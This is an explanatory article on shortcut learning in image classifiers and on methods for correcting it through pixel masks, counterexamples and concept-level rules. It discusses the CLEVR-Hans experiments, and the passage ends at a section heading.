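# Correcting image classifiers through concepts and rules

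## Right answers for wrong reasons, and what it means to correct them

An image classifier is a program that uses a picture's pixels to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of birds, or healthy and diseased lungs. Its developers supply labelled pictures rather than written definitions of the classes, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. The trained classifier sometimes relies on a criterion that no expert would accept but that happens to give the right labels. Correction through concepts and rules is a family of methods for repairing such a classifier in the words a subject expert would use ("never use colour"), so that the expert doesn't have to mark pixels on image after image.

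Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a simple case of the problem with generated pictures of geometric solids. They defined one class as pictures containing a large cube and a large cylinder, but in every training picture of that class the large cube is grey. A classifier can therefore label the training pictures correctly by responding either to a large cube and a large cylinder or to a large grey cube and a large cylinder. Only a picture with a large cylinder and a large cube of another colour, such as red, would distinguish the two rules, and the training set has none.

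### Why training permits the wrong criterion

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. For each picture it returns a probability for every class. Training compares these probabilities with the correct labels through a loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

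$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pictures and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y_i$ of picture $x_i$. A picture adds about 0.11 to the sum if its correct class gets probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1. Training repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

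Nothing in the formula refers to cubes or colours. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels but no information about what makes a bird one or the other. According to the survey, training often ends up with an unwanted criterion even when a good one is available because the unwanted one may be simpler to learn or less noisy, and a very large network can memorise the few training pictures where that criterion fails.

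The cube's grey color is a confounder, a feature that occurs with a class in the training images but does not define the class. Statisticians who study causes instead use the word for a common cause of two things that therefore occur together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for that sense and calling the misleading feature a shortcut, but most machine-learning papers use the looser sense.

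Some confounders come from the world and others from the way people collected the pictures. Waterbirds spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. In both cases, whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task, so no one can tell from the data alone. Someone sorting the pictures by habitat would want the classifier to use the background and ignore the plumage. A person has to state the intended criterion, which is the basic reason correction needs people.

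### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally test a classifier on pictures held back from training, but these come from the same collection and contain the same confounder. If every large cube in the collection is grey, a network that depends on grey scores as well as one that depends on shape. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the label, and testing on more images from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem.

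*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares a network that gets right answers for the wrong reasons to a student who memorises the textbook and does well in a multiple-choice exam. An older comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the faces of its questioners. "Clever Hans behaviour" is now a common name for the fault.

The standard way to expose a confounder is to keep its link with the class in the training images and break it in the test images. For the cubes, this means giving the large cube a random colour in every test image. A network that learned the intended rule should score about the same on both sets, while one that depends on grey should do much worse on the test images.

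Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran this test on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a coloured square in a corner that identifies the digit in training. An uncorrected network got 99.9% of the training images right but only 78.9% of the clean test images. A network trained without the squares got 98.8% of the test images right, so the digits themselves were not hard to classify. On a version with pictures of clothing, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell from 99.5% in training to 58.3% on the test, a gap of 41 points. Training without the squares still left a gap of nearly 10 points (98.7% against 89.1%) from ordinary failure to generalise, so the confounder does not explain the whole 41-point gap.

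Accuracy can fall even more sharply. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images. Stammer and colleagues report 100% accuracy on those images but 23% on the test images, where random guessing among ten digits would give 10%. On three classes of solids that include the cube and cylinder, their ordinary network scored 99.55% with the confounders in place and 70.34% with them shuffled.

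Such a test requires knowing the confounder in advance and being able to remove it. This is easy with computer-drawn solids but much harder with X-rays, where it means finding real patients who break the pattern. Delzer and Bender found that when only a few such images are available, choosing between models and tuning their settings becomes unreliable.

The experiments use several metrics. Accuracy is the share of all images the classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it gets right within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. F1 is calculated for a single class from precision $P$ (the share of images assigned to the class that belong there) and recall $R$ (the share of the class's images that the classifier finds) as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are healthy and a classifier labels every patient "healthy". Its accuracy is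 90%, its balanced accuracy is 50%, and its F1 for the ill is 0.

These figures reveal that a network relies on a confounder only if enough test images break the link between the confounder and the class. If 95 of 100 test images in a class show a grey cube, a network that relies on grey can still get 95% of that class right. Delzer and Bender therefore split each class by whether the confounder is present and average over the resulting groups, which would lower the figure for this class to 50%.

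### Heat maps, concepts and rules

A clean test can show that something is wrong with a classifier without showing what. To find out, researchers use explanations of the classifier's predictions, most often heat maps, which show the pixels or regions that mattered most for a prediction. Input gradients measure, for each pixel, how much a class's score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, where each position corresponds to a patch of the image, so its map is coarser.

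Heat maps work well when the confounder occupies its own region of the image. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to the corner of portrait photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The heat maps of a smile classifier trained on these photographs clearly highlighted the watermark, and in some pictures they didn't highlight the mouth at all.

A cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that highlights the cube cannot show which of the two the network depends on. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a highlighted red sports car, where the prediction may depend on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red. In ColorMNIST, Stammer and colleagues show a zero in the colour that all the nines had in training. The network classified it as a nine, even though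 the heat map lay on the digit, where a person would want it. An image may also not contain the confounder at all, so a handful of reassuring heat maps reveal little about the classifier as a whole.

A concept is a property or part of an image that people have a word for, such as "grey", "metal" or "beak". A concept detector is the part of a model whose output indicates whether, or how strongly, a concept is present. Developers can train detectors on images with concept labels, or search a trained network for detectors that nobody planned. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes one such search method, Network Dissection. It compares the image regions where a single unit of the network responds most strongly with the regions that people outlined for a concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. If the result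 exceeds a threshold, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

A concept activation vector represents a concept as a direction in a network's internal activations, not as a single unit. Researchers find this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that have the concept from those of images that lack it, then taking the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The slope of a class score along this direction measures how sensitive the prediction is to the concept. This measure can mislead when concepts occur together. According to Gupta and Narayanan, Goyal and colleagues raised this objection using images in which vertical lines were red and horizontal lines were green. They argued that the measure would show a strong influence of colour even if the network had learned orientation.

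Some models have the concepts built in. Teso and colleagues describe a two-level design in which a lower level computes concept values $c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x)$ from the image and an upper level predicts the class from those values alone:

$$y = f(c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x))$$

The lower level usually remains opaque, but a person can read what passes between the two.

Once a model has concepts, people can state rules about them. A rule can define what a class consists of, such as "this class contains a large cube and a large cylinder", or specify what must or must not count towards a class, such as "colour must not count towards any class". A prohibition requires less knowledge, because a person can recognise one bad reason without knowing the full definition of the class.

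### The loop of explanatory interactive learning

Finding a confounder does not remove it. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), existing methods for detecting and measuring shortcut learning lack the information one would need to reduce it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had proposed a way to connect inspection with repair, which they called explanatory interactive learning. It begins with a classifier trained on some labelled images and a pool of images still to examine. Friedrich and colleagues break each round into four steps:

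1. Select: the program picks an image from the pool, at random or by a criterion such as how uncertain the classifier is about it.
2. Explain: the classifier predicts a class, and the program produces an explanation of the prediction, for instance a heat map.
3. Obtain: a person examines both and, where necessary, corrects the label, the explanation or both.
4. Revise: the program turns the correction into a form that training can use, and trains the classifier on it.

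The rounds continue until the classifier is good enough or the budget for them runs out.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three outcomes of the person's check. If the prediction and explanation are both right, nothing needs correcting. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in any interactive labelling scheme. The new case is a right prediction with a wrong explanation. A label doesn't help there, because it only confirms what the classifier already predicts. Confirming the class of another picture with a grey cube does nothing to stop the classifier relying on grey. So the person corrects the explanation by naming what should not have counted.

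One way to revise a model is to add a loss term that penalises it for giving importance to whatever the person ruled out. Another is to add altered copies of the image to the training set, such as the same solids with the cube in other colours, under the same label. Friedrich and colleagues note that people usually find it easier to spot a wrong reason than to state the right one. But training may not find the right reason after a wrong one is removed, and the confounder may keep its influence even when the right reason is rewarded.

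Teso and colleagues observe that many studies simulate the user who corrects the model, because studies with real users take so much effort. Stammer and colleagues supplied the true class rules as feedback in their main experiment with concepts. Such results measure what happens when the feedback is perfect, not whether an expert would have spotted the fault or expressed the correction properly.

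### One prediction, one explanation, or the general policy

Suppose a two-level model has learned to rely on the colour grey, and it misclassifies a new picture of a large red cube and a large cylinder. How a person can respond depends on what she is allowed to correct.

She may be able to correct only this prediction. In an intervention, she inspects the concept values and replaces any that are wrong, and the upper level computes the class again. This works if the detector has mistaken the cube for a sphere. But the model itself doesn't change, so it can make the same mistake on the next picture. Interventions also don't help much against a confounder. In this picture, the detectors correctly label the cube as red and the error is in the upper level, so she would have to enter "grey", which is false, to get the right class.

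Correcting the explanation of the prediction goes further, because it changes the model. She indicates that colour should not have counted in this picture, and retraining reduces its influence. Only testing can show how far the change carries over to other pictures, and she may have to repeat the correction on many of them.

A person can also correct the model's general policy, with a rule such as "colour never counts". Stammer and colleagues let such feedback apply to a single image, every image of a class or the whole data set. Teso and colleagues see two advantages in editing rules: changing one clause affects many images at once, and the person can more easily foresee what the change will do. They also note that experts' rules can contradict one another, and somebody then has to resolve the conflict.

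A rule also depends on the detectors that supply its concepts. If the model's "colour" values do not track colour, forbidding their use will not remove colour from the decision. Teso and colleagues describe a proposal by Bontempelli and colleagues to first establish whether the error comes from the concepts or from the way the model combines them, and only then ask the person for the matching correction.

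## Marking the wrong pixels: correction through heat maps

Rules over concepts require a model with concept detectors, but pixel-level feedback requires only an ordinary classifier and a heat map on which a person can mark regions. This feedback can work very well when the confounder occupies a separate region of the image.

### A penalty on forbidden pixels

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) add a term to the training loss that penalises the network's sensitivity to pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. They measure sensitivity with the input gradient. Where this gradient is zero, small changes to a pixel have almost no effect on the output.

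The person's feedback takes the form of a mask $A$. Its entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ should be irrelevant in picture $n$, and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for picture $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, summed instead of averaged. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small, a common precaution against memorising the training set.

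The middle term corrects the classifier. It takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities at every pixel and multiplies it by the mask, which removes all unmarked pixels. It then squares the result so that positive and negative influence count equally. For example, a picture with two marked pixels whose gradients are 0.3 and −0.1 adds 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 to the sum. An unannotated picture adds nothing. The term then scales the sum by $\lambda_1$.

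The logarithms matter because networks are often very confident. Suppose a two-class network converts a single score $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $s$. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is about 0.01, so a penalty on the gradient of $p$ would be tiny even if the score depended heavily on a marked pixel. The gradient of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $s$, and at $p = 0.99$ this factor is −0.98. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice.

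They also considered requiring large gradients at relevant pixels. They decided against it because even a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient when the image is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because a person's mask may be imprecise.

Developers usually choose settings like $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out images, but here those images contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference to the network, but a far larger value reduced its accuracy to chance.

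They introduced DecoyMNIST to test the method. In their version the corner square is grey, with brightness $255 - 25y$ for a training digit $y$ and random brightness in the test images. Their uncorrected network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares masked in training, the network got about 96% of the test images right, matching its accuracy on ordinary digits.

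A person may not need to annotate every image. In another test, Ross and colleagues used tiny pictures that two rules classified equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until they masked the corners. Switching it to the top-row rule took about 1,000 annotated pictures, 5% of the set, but 50 were enough when every training step included some of them.

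One weakness of the method is that a gradient describes the network only very close to an image, so it can be small at the training image and large a short distance away. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises sensitivity throughout a ball around each training image. Computing this exactly is intractable, but the paper reports better results than earlier methods on all its datasets, which include DecoyMNIST and a benchmark derived from medical diagnosis. It also reports effective correction with only 20% of the training images annotated.

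### Pulling the heat map towards the right region

A person who knows where the evidence is can mark that instead. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee et al., 2019) applied this to networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often rely on the wording of the question, answering "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas even if the ones in the picture are unripe. The researchers used existing records of where people look for an answer, collected by having participants sharpen parts of a blurred picture until they could answer confidently. These records covered about 6% of the training data.

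HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, gives each candidate region of a picture two scores. The human score compares people's attention inside the region with their attention outside it. The network's score comes from the gradient of the correct answer with respect to the region's features. Because the two scores have different scales, the loss compares only how they rank the regions. Whenever the network ranks two regions in the opposite order from people, the loss grows by the difference between the network's scores for those regions.

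On a test where the common answers differ from those in training, HINT reached 46.73% accuracy, compared with 41.17% for the best earlier method with the same base network. The earlier method had no human attention data, so the comparison favours HINT somewhat. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the loss to the network's attention weights, which control how much each region contributes to later layers. This did little to reduce the reliance on wording, because the later layers could still ignore information from the right region.

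Later work on image classifiers uses a simpler loss under the same name. Stammer and colleagues take the squared difference between a mask and the heat map:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\left(A_{id} - \hat{e}_{id}\right)^2$$

In this formula, $A_{id}$ is 1 for pixels that should count, and $\hat{e}_{id}$ is the value of the heat map at pixel $d$ of image $i$. This reverses the meaning of $A_{id}$ in the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The loss is lowest when the heat map is 1 everywhere inside the marked region and 0 everywhere outside. An expert who outlines a whole leaf may only mean that the evidence is somewhere on it, but the loss favours a network for which every part of the leaf counts equally.

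*GridVQA-X* (2026), a framework for testing explanation methods, still uses this kind of supervision. It varies a loss on image regions to produce two models for comparison, one that relies on the relevant regions and one that relies on planted statistical shortcuts.

### Altered copies of the image

Both kinds of loss need a classifier with usable gradients. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, works with any classifier because it changes the training images rather than the loss. It explains a prediction with LIME, which divides an image into components, observes how the prediction changes when components are included or removed, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A component with a non-zero weight $w_j$ in that model contributed to the prediction.

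The person lists the components that contributed but should not have. For each one, the program makes $c$ copies of the image, changing that component and keeping the label. It can randomise the component, give it a different value, or take its value from another training image of the same class. The last option would not help with the grey cube, because every other large cube in the class is also grey.

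A linear classifier shows why the copies work. It scores an image as $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the image's features. Suppose two copies $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ differ only in the irrelevant feature and have to receive the same score. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$w \cdot \left(\phi(\bar{x}_1) - \phi(\bar{x}_2)\right) = 0$$

Everything the copies share cancels out, so the weight on the irrelevant feature has to be zero. Ordinary training only approximates this, because it requires the copies to get the same label but not the same score.

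Teso and Kersting tested the method on greyscale pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner, whose shade identified the class in training. The uncorrected network got 48% of the test images right. Adding one altered copy of every training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as the gradient penalty. The feedback was simulated and correctly identified every irrelevant component. Copies also help less if the classifier cannot easily represent the intended rule. In a test with small coloured grids, they clearly steered a classifier that favours a few features but had little effect on one that tends to spread its weight over many.

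### Diseased leaves on agar

The best practical evidence for pixel-level feedback comes from plant science. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves inoculated with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*. They cut small discs from the leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. This gave 504 healthy and 1,906 inoculated samples, 2,410 in total, though only about half of the inoculated ones had visible spots. They put all pictures of a disc in either the training set or the test set, so that a network could not succeed by recognising individual discs.

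One network used hyperspectral images, which record reflected light at many wavelengths from the visible range into the near infrared. Its balanced accuracy was 99%, suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that it classified inoculated samples based on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under inoculated leaves than under healthy ones.

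A plant physiologist examined the predictions and heat maps and concluded that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned her judgement into a mask for each image, with 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else. They then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the gradients of the last convolutional layer, from which Grad-CAM builds its maps. They penalised wrong reasons rather than rewarding right ones because even experts in this field are often unsure what a valid explanation looks like.

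After retraining, the heat maps lay on the leaf and, for inoculated samples, often on the spots themselves. Balanced accuracy fell only to 95%, so the network could still classify many leaves without visible symptoms. To test whether it had stopped using the agar, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value, since they had no pictures free of the confounder:

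| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The corrected network was more accurate with both replacements, but its accuracy was still 8 to 13 points lower than on the original images. It may have retained some dependence on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it in other ways. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the gain was 6 points with one replacement and 32 with the other.

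The correction failed for a second network, which used ordinary colour images of the same leaves. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network reliably ignore the background. They attribute this to a lack of alternative evidence in the colour images, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that those images do not contain.

The same study also tested the penalty on everyday photographs, where only pictures of horses had a text tag in the corner. Afterwards the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs of horses came from the same collection, so accuracy may have fallen only because the network lost a cue that worked there, though only a test without tags could confirm this.

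The physiologist's feedback was close to a rule, "ignore the background", and was easy to apply because every picture divides cleanly into leaf and background. Other images don't divide as cleanly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) maps shortcut regions across a whole population of images and uses the map to adjust a network's predictions. This helped clearly on portrait photographs but only modestly on chest X-rays. The paper suggests as one reason that fluid around the lungs does not appear in a fixed place, so a shared map cannot target the shortcut as precisely.

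### When the heat map is already in the right place

The decoy squares, the agar and the text tag are all in separate parts of the image from the evidence the classifier should use. Stammer and colleagues checked five earlier datasets with confounders and found the same separation in all but ColorMNIST. Much of the success of pixel-level feedback therefore comes from problems that suit it.

In ColorMNIST the confounder is the colour of the digit itself. The simple network that scored 100% in training and 23% in testing already focused on the digit, according to its heat map. The squared-error version of HINT therefore has little to correct, because a mask drawn around the digit largely matches the existing map. Penalising the background doesn't help either, because the network doesn't depend on it. If a person marks the digit as irrelevant, the penalty suppresses its shape along with its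 colour.

Marking individual colour channels does not solve the problem. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network has three gradients there, $g_R$, $g_G$ and $g_B$. If the network ignores colour, shifting a little brightness from red to green should not affect the output, while brightening all three channels together may. This requires

$$g_R = g_G = g_B$$

with a common value that can be far from zero. But at this pixel the penalty of Ross and colleagues is

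$$(A_R\,g_R)^2 + (A_G\,g_G)^2 + (A_B\,g_B)^2$$

Marking a channel pushes its gradient towards zero, so a binary mask cannot require the channels' gradients to be equal without also pushing them towards zero. Marking only red, for example, suppresses the strokes of a pure red digit, which exist only in that channel, and still lets the network tell green digits from blue ones by colour.

A programmer could instead penalise the differences, with $(g_R - g_G)^2 + (g_G - g_B)^2$. That would express "ignore the colour", at least for small changes, but it would be a definition of a concept in terms of pixel values rather than a mask, and it would apply to every image at once. Such a definition is possible because colour has a simple relation to the three channels, but nobody has an equally short formula for "metal" or "beak".

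Stammer and colleagues claim more cautiously that correcting ColorMNIST through a loss on the colour channels is "non-trivial and inconvenient". They cite Rieger and colleagues, who penalised explanations by a different method and reached only 31% on a version with inverted test colours. When Stammer and colleagues tried to correct a model on the geometric solids, using perfect masks around the relevant objects, test accuracy rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%.

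### Could one simply change the colours?

An obvious alternative to correcting the heat map is to edit the images. Giving every training digit a random colour would break the link between colour and class. This is Teso and Kersting's counterexample method with colour as the component to randomise, and it is a sensible remedy for ColorMNIST.

Converting the images to greyscale can leave some of the colour cue in place. A common conversion weights red by 0.30, green by 0.59 and blue by 0.11, so a pure green digit comes out about twice as bright as a pure red one. If all the threes were green and all the sevens red, the network could still separate them by brightness. To prevent this, the images would also need equal brightness across classes.

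Both edits depend on someone knowing that colour is the problem, which the heat map does not reveal. According to Stammer and colleagues, the network's mistake of classifying the zero as a nine makes sense only to someone who knows that all the nines in training had that colour. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows a related problem with a confounder that does have its own region. The researchers put a red patch on training pictures of sheep, and the network then classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that picture could not highlight the missing patch. The researchers could identify the patch as the cause only by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

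The person also has to know where colour is irrelevant. In the three-class set of solids built by Stammer and colleagues, grey is a confounder for the large cube in the first class, but the third class is defined by a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. Converting the images to greyscale or recolouring every object at random would remove information that defines the third class. A correct edit must recolour only the large cube in pictures of the first class. In the second class, the confounder is the material of a small sphere, which is metal in every training picture, so changing its colour would not help. These edits are easy if the scenes can be rendered again by computer, but editing photographs requires a way to change one property of one object and keep the rest of the picture realistic.

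Image generation can do part of this work. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines feedback from a teacher with counterfactual explanations, which are images altered to change the classifier's prediction. The paper reports that this method outperformed alternative approaches on five datasets without prior knowledge of the confounders. This weakens the objection that the person must suspect colour before starting, because an altered image can show her the confounder. She still has to judge that the altered property of the object should not affect its class, and she could also state that judgement directly as a rule.

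## Forbidding an attribute by rule: the CLEVR-Hans experiments

To apply rules such as "never use grey", Stammer and colleagues built a classifier with the two-level design described earlier. The first part lists the objects in a picture with their attributes, and the second predicts the class from that list. A person corrects the second part by marking entries in the list, much as the plant physiologist marked pixels with masks. The researchers call this method neuro-symbolic explanatory interactive learning, where "neuro-symbolic" means that neural networks work with symbols a person can read, such as "cube" and "metal".

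### From a picture to a table of objects

The first part uses Slot Attention, a module developed by Locatello and colleagues. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of features, and ten vectors called slots then compete for the positions in the grid. If $F$ stands for the features and $S$ for the slots, the share of each position that goes to each slot is

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{k(F)\cdot q(S)^T}{\sqrt{D'}}\right)$$

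Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps, and $D'$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax makes the shares at each position add up to 1 across the slots, so when one slot's share grows, the others' combined share shrinks. The module then updates each slot, relying most on the positions where that slot has a large share. It computes the shares and updates the slots three times. Ideally each slot ends up representing one object, and a small network predicts that object's attributes.

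The output is a table with a row for each slot and columns for attribute values such as "large", "cube", "metal" and "grey". For shape, size and colour, the program enters 1 for the most likely value and 0 for the others. Other columns give the object's position as numbers between 0 and 1.

The order of the rows is arbitrary, so the second part must give the same output for any order. Stammer and colleagues used a Set Transformer, a network by Lee and colleagues with this property. Two layers update each row with a weighted mixture of information from all the rows, which lets the network detect that a large cube and a large cylinder occur together. The network then pools the rows into a single vector and computes the class probabilities from it.

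The researchers first trained Slot Attention on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of geometric solids for testing visual reasoning. The training labels gave the attributes of every object. The Set Transformer then learned the classes from the tables.

### Scoring the cells

To find out which cells of the table led to a prediction, Stammer and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues. It starts from an empty table $\tilde z$, in which every cell is 0, and gradually turns it into the actual table $z$. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the class output $g$ is to each cell:

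$$IG_j(z) = (z_j - \tilde z_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\tilde z + \alpha(z-\tilde z))}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient at the actual table alone could be misleading, because it is small once the network assigns a class a probability near 1. Integrating the gradient from the empty table to the actual one includes the points where that probability was still rising.

A cell that contains 0 always scores 0 because of the factor $z_j - \tilde z_j$. "Grey" can therefore appear in an explanation only if some object in the picture is grey. These explanations also cannot show that a prediction depended on something being absent.

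The researchers keep only positive scores, so the explanation should be $\hat e_j = \max(IG_j(z), 0)$ for each cell $j$. The paper's formula has "min" instead, which would keep only the negative scores. It also sums over the cells, although the loss requires a separate score for each one. Both appear to be notation errors, because the surrounding text describes a threshold that leaves positive importance.

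The program also makes a heat map from the table. It selects every slot with at least one cell above a chosen importance threshold and adds up the image regions assigned to those slots. A person can then see which objects the classifier used, as well as which of their attributes.

### From a rule to a mask

The program has to turn a person's rule into a mask over the table, with a 1 in each cell the rule concerns. For "grey must not count", it marks the grey column in every row. For "a picture of this class contains a large cube", it has to find the row with the large cube, which can differ from picture to picture, and mark the "large" and "cube" cells in that row. The program checks rules against the table that Slot Attention produced, so if Slot Attention misclassifies the cube as a sphere, the mask omits it.

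For picture $i$ of class $j$, the program combines the rules for that picture, for its class and for the whole collection:

$$A^s_i = A^{\text{sample}}_i \lor A^{\text{class}}_j \lor A^{\text{all}}$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or": a cell gets a 1 if any of the three masks has a 1 there.

The masks enter training through a loss with two parts, which the researchers add to the usual cross-entropy:

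$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lambda\sum_{i} r(A^v_i,\hat e^h_i) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i} r(A^s_i,\hat e^g_i)$$

The first sum compares a pixel mask $A^v_i$ with the heat map $\hat e^h_i$ of the objects used. The second compares the table mask $A^s_i$ with the cell scores $\hat e^g_i$. The function $r$ can be either of the losses from pixel-level feedback: the squared-error version of HINT, which encourages importance in the right places, or Ross and colleagues' penalty on sensitivity in the wrong places.

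Stammer and colleagues used only the second sum to correct the concept model. They assumed that Slot Attention detected the objects almost perfectly and that any fault lay in the Set Transformer. They also argued that earlier work had already shown how to correct visual explanations. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a person could correct both parts together.

Training on Integrated Gradients also requires calculating how the explanation changes with the network's weights. Stammer and colleagues' published code includes a standard explanation library with one line changed to keep the gradients needed for this calculation.

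### "Never use grey" in numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows what the penalty does. A picture contains a large grey cube and a large red cylinder:

| Object | large | cube | cylinder | grey | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A simple scorer can stand in for the Set Transformer. It starts at −6 and adds 5 for every "grey", 1 for every "large", "cube" or "cylinder", and nothing for "red". The picture scores 3, which the function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability of 0.95 for the class. If the cube were red, the score would be −2 and the probability 0.12. Integrated Gradients, applied to the score, assigns 5 to the cube's "grey", 1 to each of the four cells for size and shape, and 0 to the rest. These add up to 9, the difference between the picture's score of 3 and an empty table's score of −6.

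The person now forbids grey, and the program marks the grey column in both rows. Ross and colleagues' penalty multiplies the score's gradient of 5 at each marked cell by $1-2p$, which gives about −0.905 × 5 = −4.5, and then squares the result. Each cell contributes about 20.5, for a total of 41. The cylinder's cell counts even though the cylinder isn't grey, because raising that cell's value would raise the score. The cross-entropy for this picture is only 0.05, so the penalty is much larger and training reduces the weight on grey.

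That lowers the picture's score, and cross-entropy then pushes the other weights up. If "grey" ends at 0 and "large", "cube" and "cylinder" at 2.25 each, the score is 3 again, whatever the colour of the cube, and the penalty is zero. The rule doesn't specify size or shape, so the network had to learn from the class labels that they matter.

A person who knows the whole definition can give more direct feedback. She marks "large" and "cube" for the cube and "large" and "cylinder" for the cylinder, and leaves the other cells at 0. If the program scales the cell scores so that the largest is 1, "grey" starts at 1 and the four correct cells start at 0.2. The squared error is then $1^2 + 4 \times 0.8^2 = 3.56$, and it falls to zero when the four correct cells score 1 and "grey" scores 0.

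A network could satisfy the rule against grey and still use grey indirectly. Every object in CLEVR has one of eight colours, so an object that has none of the other seven must be grey. The network could ignore the grey column and count those seven colours as evidence against the class whenever they occur on a large cube. Forbidding all eight colours would prevent this, but some classes in the experiments depend on colour, so the person would have to limit the wider rule to the classes where colour is irrelevant.

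### Two collections of pictures

Stammer and colleagues created two datasets, CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, named after CLEVR and Clever Hans. Each class has 3,000 training pictures, 750 validation pictures with the same confounders as the training set, and 750 test pictures without them. CLEVR-Hans3 consists of the three classes of solids described earlier. The second class is defined by a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class, with the blue and the yellow sphere, has no confounder.

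A picture can contain part of another class's definition, but no picture satisfies the complete definitions of two classes. For example, a picture of the second class may contain a large grey cube but no large cylinder.

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four with more complicated definitions:

- a small cyan object in front of two red ones, where the cyan object is always a small cube in training but can have any shape and size in the test;
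- at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one;
- three spheres in the left half of the picture, in some cases together with three metal cylinders in the right half;
- three metal cylinders in the right half.

The paper counts four of the seven classes as confounded, but according to Stammer and colleagues' appendix, only three have a feature that changes between training and test. The fourth is presumably the class with three spheres on the left. The extra cylinders appear in 10% of its pictures in both training and test, so the test cannot show whether a network relies on whether the cylinders are present.

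### Correction with the full definitions

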